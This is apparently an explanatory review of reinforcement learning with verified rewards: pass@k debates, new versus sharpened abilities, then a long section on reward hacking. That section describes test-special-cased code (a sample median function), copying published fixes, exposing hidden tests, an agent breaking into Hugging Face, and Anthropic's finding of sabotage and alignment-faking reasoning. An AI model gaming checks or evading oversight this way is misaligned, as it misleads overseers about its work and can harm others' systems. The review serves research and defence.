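The token limit alone can change the result. Yang found no crossing for DeepScaleR on one set of 1,000 problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one with 16,000 and a clear one with 32,000. With 8,000 tokens, 31% of the starting model's answers hit the limit and counted as wrong, compared with 12% of the trained model's.

A test may also fail to show a crossing because it is too small. Yang estimates that the 16,000-token test of ProRL, with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts each, had only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss of the expected size. In *What Broke & Why*, the team canceled a planned longer run based on a much smaller test, in which the base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The guide notes that 30 problems can't give a precise estimate and that a recipe like ProRL's might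 behave differently.

### Why training loses some problems

The drift-penalty optimum raises the success rate on every problem that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so a theory that treats each problem separately can't explain why the success rate falls on some of them. The cause must be something that problems share. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies. If one strategy solves problem A and only another solves B, making the first more likely makes the second less likely. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only one that works on some problems, every gain in pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. If one strategy does at least as well as the others on every problem, training can favor it without lowering any problem's success rate.

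The theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies and fixes how well each one works, so training in this model can only change how often each strategy appears. This assumption rules out the possibility that RLVR creates or improves a strategy, although Liu presents the theorem as settling the dispute.

Yang's measurements show that the trained model got worse at a few problems, although the average hard problem became easier for it. The starting model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Over the whole set, the trained model never solved 33 problems that the starting model had solved at least once, and it solved 11 that the starting model had not.

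Chance accounts for some of these changes. Even if training changes nothing, a model that solves a problem in 1 of 128 attempts on average will fail all 128 attempts 37% of the time. But in a related test of ProRL, Yang resampled 22 such lost problems, and 13 were still unsolved after 4,352 attempts.

On the lost problems, the trained models usually finished their answers but repeatedly gave the same wrong result. In one case, a model identified the overlap between regions that the correct solution depends on, then expressed doubt and returned to the wrong answer, which it gave in 125 of 128 attempts. For nine lost problems, Yang also gave the ProRL model the beginning of a correct solution. The first 128 tokens never helped, and even the first 4,096 led to a correct answer only 17% of the time.

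Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and, separately, with SFT on 1,405 reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems, GRPO gained about 23 points with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), and SFT gained 12. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. After 4,096 attempts they trailed it by 10 to 17 problems, while the SFT model led it by 24. This agrees with the distillation result, where the model also learned from worked solutions. The GRPO losses were about half a percent of the problems, much smaller than the gains at $k=1$.

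### Evidence for new skills

Controlled tasks let researchers know what a model learned before reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models that had first learned separate component skills with one that had practiced the combined task. Reinforcement learning on combined tasks helped both. When SFT had covered only the component skills, the reinforcement-learned model's advantage over the SFT model kept growing as the number of attempts rose to 512. When SFT had already covered the combined task, the SFT model caught up within 32 attempts. Verified rewards can evidently teach a model to combine skills it already has in ways it almost never would have by chance.

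*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar dependence on earlier training. Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint, but only pass@1 when applied after SFT on solutions to the same questions. The paper suggests that SFT had already taught the solutions, leaving less for reinforcement learning to discover, though 32 attempts per question is a small number for testing this.

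The same objection applies more strongly to *KARL* (2026), which trained agents to search for information. After three rounds, the trained model did better with two attempts than the base model did with 16. Sharpening could also produce this result. For example, if training raised the success rate per attempt from 3% to 40%, the trained model would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, compared with 39% for the base model in 16. The base model would catch up if given a few hundred attempts.

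Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gain at high $k$. They first used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of the model's ability, beyond which ordinary RLVR gets no signal. A teacher model then wrote solutions to only 20 problems near that limit, and the model trained on these before returning to GRPO. After three such rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR had lowered it by half a point. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher.

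*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) describes an attempt by Zhang and colleagues to reconcile the two camps. They argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning adds ability when pre-training has left room for improvement and the training tasks are hard but within reach. This fits most of the results above. It also makes a general verdict on RLVR less useful, because the same algorithm can sharpen existing abilities on one set of problems and add new ones on another.

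### A better checker after training stalls

When RLVR stops improving a model, the cause may be the feedback rather than the model. Wu and Raghunathan (*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems until its accuracy stopped rising. They then added a second copy of the model as a checker, which reads an attempt, accepts or rejects it, and explains what is wrong.

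An untrained checker is poor at this, but finding an error is easier with a correct solution to compare against. Wu and Raghunathan used this difference in three steps:

1. They showed the checker a problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution. The resulting criticism served as the teaching signal.
2. They trained the checker to write similar criticism without seeing the reference solution, and also rewarded it when its verdict agreed with the answer key.
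3. They trained the original model to revise its attempts in response to the checker. The answer key still determined the reward, based on the final revision.

The training rewarded only revised answers, but first attempts also improved. The "hardest" problems are those the original Qwen3-8B never solved in 32 attempts, and it solved the "hard" ones less than 20% of the time.

| | Hardest problems | Hard problems |
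|---|---|---|
| RLVR until accuracy stalled, first attempt | 10.7% | 36.7% |
| After training with the checker, first attempt | 14.7% | 47.7% |

Spending the same extra computation on ordinary RLVR brought no gain. With up to 20 rounds of checking at test time, the new model scored 27.3% on the hardest problems, compared with 16.1% for the model given only more RLVR.

Reference solutions, a form of human input that ordinary RLVR doesn't use, account for part of this. But when the model criticized its own attempts without seeing a reference solution, first-attempt accuracy on both sets together still rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% for the full method. So a model that has plateaued under RLVR may still be able to learn more from its own attempts and an answer key. However, these figures are averages over single attempts, and a problem with a 2% success rate has a 52% chance of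 showing no success in 32 attempts, so the original model could probably already solve some of the hardest problems occasionally.

### The 2026 mathematics results

The models in these experiments mostly had between 1 and 32 billion parameters and worked on contest problems. The leading systems now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least a decade, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026). In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month.

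No one had solved these problems before, so the model can't have recalled the solutions from its corpus. But the dispute over RLVR is about where in training the ability arose, and OpenAI has described the relevant details only in general terms. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* (2025) reported that the company had increased both the computing for reinforcement learning and the time for reasoning tenfold and still saw clear gains. Another OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder reported that OpenAI described this model as a general-purpose reasoning system developed with reinforcement learning, and that critics objected to the lack of information about its data, design and cost.

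In an interview with Scientific American, the researchers behind the olympiad model explained reinforcement learning as rewarding good behavior. They said that they had let the model think for hours and that proofs are hard to grade. It is unclear from their description how much of the reward came from a verifier and how much from a learned judge. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI said that the model used for a 2026 proof about the unit distance problem was a general-purpose one, without special training for mathematics or for that problem.

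These statements make reinforcement learning a plausible source of the ability, but they include no comparison with the base models. That comparison would give both models the same problems and the same total computing. Matching only the number of attempts would be misleading, because one attempt lasting hours may use more computing than thousands of short ones.

### What pass@k can and cannot measure

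Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves within $k$ attempts. It can't show that a model is unable to solve a problem. With 256 attempts, success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both usually yield no correct answer. With 4,096 attempts, the first rate gives a 98% chance of at least one correct answer and the second only 4%. Yang therefore advises researchers to sample at the $k$ they want to make claims about, since curves fitted to 256 attempts could not reliably predict which model would lead at 4,096.

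There is also no natural value of $k$, the number of attempts allowed, at which a solution stops being new. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model would solve everything, and all training would count as sharpening existing ability. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the proof once in ten billion attempts on average. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the proof about 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice it could not complete the proof. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge ability by individual steps or by whole solutions.

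The value of a high pass@k also depends on whether someone can pick out the correct answer. A proof checker can find the one correct proof among thousands of attempts, so losing rare solutions matters for a system like AlphaProof. The loss also limits further training, which can only reinforce solutions that the model still finds. For a question without an automatic check, one correct answer among 256 is of little use, and the gain in pass@1 matters more.

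## Observed cases of models gaming their verifiers

A rising pass rate can also mean that a model has learned to pass the check without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. A common argument for verified rewards is that they rule this out, because a fixed program scores the output and there is no reward model to exploit.

### Why a fixed rule can be gamed

A deterministic verifier always gives the same answer the same mark, even when that mark is wrong. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes most training measures as proxies. Passing unit tests is a proxy for working code, and user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

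Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and the model can see the two tests at the bottom.

```python
def median(xs):
    if xs == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if xs == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

Both tests pass and the reward is 1, but the function returns nothing for any other list. The leap-year program described earlier also passed its tests with wrong code, but it was a real attempt at the task, while this function only fits the tests.

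In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if no change in a model's behavior can raise it while lowering the true reward. They prove that when the model can adopt any mixture of behaviors, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviors the same way the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The proof applies whether the proxy is a fixed program or a learned model. It shows that in all other cases such a change in behavior exists, but not that training will find it.

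Training is most likely to reinforce a cheat on hard problems. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task it can't solve honestly, and one of them cheats successfully. GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure −0.38. On an easy task where six honest programs and one cheat pass, all seven get +0.38, so training doesn't favor the cheat over honest work. A cheat may also work on every task that uses the same kind of test, whereas an honest solution usually works on only one. Larger batches therefore don't cancel out the errors from cheats, because those errors push training in the same direction.

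A model's opportunities to cheat depend on the verifier. Answer matchers and proof checkers leave few. Most documented cases involve coding agents, which have far more freedom because they work on a computer where they may be able to look up an existing fix or change the tests.

### Cheating during training

OpenAI found clear examples of models gaming their verifiers in its own training runs. Rogero quotes reasoning in which models notice that a test checks only a return value and decide to produce that value without doing the work. Some of them call this a "hack". *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. These models were not just making programming errors that happened to pass.

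There is less evidence on how cheating changes during training. Alibaba's Qwen team tracked a coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified during training, with and without a program that blocked known cheats. Rogero takes the result as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself, but a benchmark score doesn't measure how often a model cheats because it counts honest and dishonest solutions alike. When the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, where the real fixes are public, the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

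In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned OpenAI's o3 on claims about what users, developers and the grading program prefer, then tested which it prioritized when human instructions and the grader conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. Thaman also links reinforcement learning in post-training to higher rates of reward hacking. The clearest controlled result is still from *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, where rewarding only completion made the model much less likely to finish tasks within the rules.

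Studies disagree about whether stronger models cheat more:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Cursor, a maker of coding tools | Stronger models generally cheat more, except among GPT models |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Stronger models generally cheat more, except among Claude models |
| *SpecBench* | Stronger models cheat less |
| METR, an independent evaluator | GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model on METR's software tasks |

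Part of the disagreement may come from what "stronger" means. Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, and the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Opus might have solved some of those tasks anyway. But if benchmark scores include this much retrieval, a model's rank depends partly on how well it cheats.

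A model can also become better at finding loopholes without becoming more inclined to use them. Rajan's search for loopholes, described earlier, showed that a stronger model finds more of them when asked to look. But a model that can solve the task has less to gain from a loophole. Thaman found that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to on harder versions, which fits the GRPO example. A stronger model may therefore cheat less on a fixed set of tasks but just as much on the harder tasks that developers then give it.

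### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They taught a pre-trained model about certain ways to cheat on programming tests, either by training it further on synthetic documents describing the cheats or by describing them in the prompt, depending on the version of the experiment. They then ran reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Claude's training, choosing tasks whose tests they knew to be vulnerable.

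The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores rose sharply on all their measures of other misconduct, although no reward had encouraged that misconduct. The model reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with fictional malicious users. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, including code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims.

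MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its pre-training corpus to associate cheating with other bad behavior, so rewarding cheating made the other behavior more likely too. If they are right, the damage depends on what the model associates with cheating as well as on the cheating itself, and they could test this by changing the instructions.

The researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This is strong evidence for the researchers' explanation, because only the framing changed, while the tests and the reward stayed the same. The method still leaves a problem for a developer who wants working code, since the model keeps cheating during training.

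Preventing the model from cheating also prevented the misconduct, but this requires developers to find and close the loopholes or reliably detect their use. RLHF on a wide variety of tasks worked too. Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation but left the misconduct in place on more complex tasks, such as working as a coding agent. Human feedback could thus correct some of the misconduct, but only in situations like those where people gave it.

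MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model about the cheats and chose tasks where they worked, so the experiment shows what can follow from learning to cheat, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training. Developers who patch the worst loopholes early might never see such a sharp change. The experiment also can't show that verified rewards are worse than learned ones in this respect, because it didn't compare this model with one that learned to deceive a reward model to the same extent.

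Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that an August 2026 Anthropic study again found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave misconduct that appears only in certain contexts. Rogero lists this as a gap in inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend only as one layer of defense.

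### Cheating by released models

The broadest comparison of released models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
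|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom models are far too large to be chance, but those between models ranked next to each other could be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios can also hide a pattern, because a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

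These figures don't show that verified rewards cause cheating, because the models also differ in pre-training, safety training, size and instructions, and Gray Swan has no versions trained without verified rewards to compare them with. Leading developers generally use such rewards, yet cheating rates range from under 1% to over 60%, which suggests that the method alone doesn't determine how much a model cheats. How carefully developers build their tests and what other training they add probably matter a great deal.

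Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also wider than gaming a verifier. It includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The deletion could have come from training on incomplete checks or from carelessness.

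Whether a model cheats can depend on what it has just read, even without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no record of teammates' work, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

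Models can also learn shortcuts without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models trained on labeled X-rays to detect pneumonia. The models learned partly to recognize which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar sources.

Other tests also show that the problem is widespread, but at different rates. The UK's AI Security Institute counted actions as cheating if its cybersecurity tests ruled them out of scope or explicitly prohibited them. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), every model the institute tested attempted to cheat at least some of the time, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterward, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The institute used a language model to find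 the cases and treats its rates as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

Less is known about everyday use. According to Rogero, the AI research organization Transluce examined real coding conversations and classified nearly 2% as containing severe cases of overstating success or weakening review. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model labeled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these complaints, and the collection doesn't count sessions in which nothing went wrong, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

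### Fooling a program and fooling a reward model

Learned rewards fail too. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Rogero recounts OpenAI's explanation that a reward model built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality happened to score answers mentioning such creatures higher. Models trained on that reward mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used their answers to fine-tune new models, which strengthened the habit.

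No one wrote the preference for goblins as a rule. A reward model has countless small preferences like it, which nobody can list in advance, and training can gradually amplify any of them, as may have happened in DeepSeek's long run with its helpfulness reward. A test suite usually has fewer gaps, and a programmer can read it, but a cheat that gets through a gap receives the full reward at once, so cheating can spread quickly, as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

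Verified rewards are also easier to repair than reward models, provided that someone notices the cheating. A developer who discovers that agents are copying published fixes can block access to them and rerun the same tests. Correcting a reward model usually means collecting new comparisons and retraining it, and the new model will have unknown biases.

The advantage of verified rewards is largest when the model can submit only a short answer, and is less clear for agents. A chat model that exploits a reward model typically produces flattery or padding, whereas an agent that games a test can affect other people's systems. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*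 relays AISI's warning that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if they don't cheat more often.

### High scores and real help

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, made a broader criticism in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. As Field (2026) summarizes it in *'Sock puppets'*, training gives AI an incentive to score well instead of teaching it to help people, and more capable systems are learning to game the scoring. Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, who hosted the lectures, call RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure".

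The criticism is aimed first at human ratings, but it still applies when a program replaces the raters. A model that solves a problem to help the user and one that solves it only for the score earn the same reward. They differ when the score conflicts with the user's interests, and the verifier provides no information in those cases. The o3 study suggests that training can make a model more likely to favor the grader in such conflicts, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that the effects can extend well beyond tests. Neither shows that models in ordinary training end up pursuing only scores, and the low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI models are hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy training on scores must produce constant cheating.

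Christiano's critics and other developers can point to several defenses, starting with better tests. Rogero finds general agreement that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking, but adds that developers usually can't prevent every form of cheating, because more capable models find more ways to cheat on hard tasks.

Hidden checks are another. A single test that the model can't see, such as the median of 5, 9 and 7, would expose the function above. Whether this is enough depends on how often the checks catch a cheat. Suppose they catch a share $d$ of cheats and give those a reward of 0, while an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$. Cheating earns $1-d$ on average, so honest work pays better only if

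$$s > 1-d.$$

On a problem that the model solves honestly 10% of the time, the checks must catch more than 90% of cheats to make cheating less rewarding than honest work, if a detected cheat scores zero. If a detected cheat loses one point instead, the expected reward for cheating is $1-2d$, where $d$ is the fraction of cheats caught, and catching more than 45% is enough. Mistakenly penalizing honest solutions would discourage them too. The model must also be unable to see the hidden tests. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to reveal a task's hidden tests.

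*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) deliberately plants loopholes in tasks. A program can detect when a model uses them, without relying on human inspection or another model's judgment. This measures a model's willingness to cheat, although a model that avoids the planted loopholes may still use others.

Asking a model not to cheat doesn't reliably prevent cheating. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. All the rates METR lists are multiples of 5%, which suggests small samples, so the increase may be due to chance. But none of the prompts brought the rate below 70%.

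Developers can also combine rewards so that a model has to satisfy more than one measure, as *Shortcuts and Boundaries* does with its penalty for rule-breaking. A learned judge can look for problems that no test covers, such as code written only for the visible cases, but a model can exploit the judge's reward too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, found that detecting and penalizing particular patterns of cheating during training reduces cheating but does not eliminate it.

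Human audit is the remaining defense. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its transcript-reading tool found in past benchmark runs, and Microsoft has people review suspicious cases from training. Random audits can miss rare cheats even when people read thousands of answers. Reading one in a thousand of the answers R1-Zero wrote in training would mean reading about 5,300, and if one answer in 10,000 used a new cheat, that sample would have a 59% chance of containing none. Auditors therefore need automatic tools to choose what they read, and their work adds back some of the human labor that verified rewards were meant to save.

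These defenses bring the score closer to what people want, which addresses part of Christiano's concern in practice, but they leave open what a model will do where no check applies. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's further point that AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for. A model could therefore have a low cheating rate on a public benchmark either because it is habitually honest or because it guesses well which runs count, and its behavior would differ between the two cases only in ungraded work.
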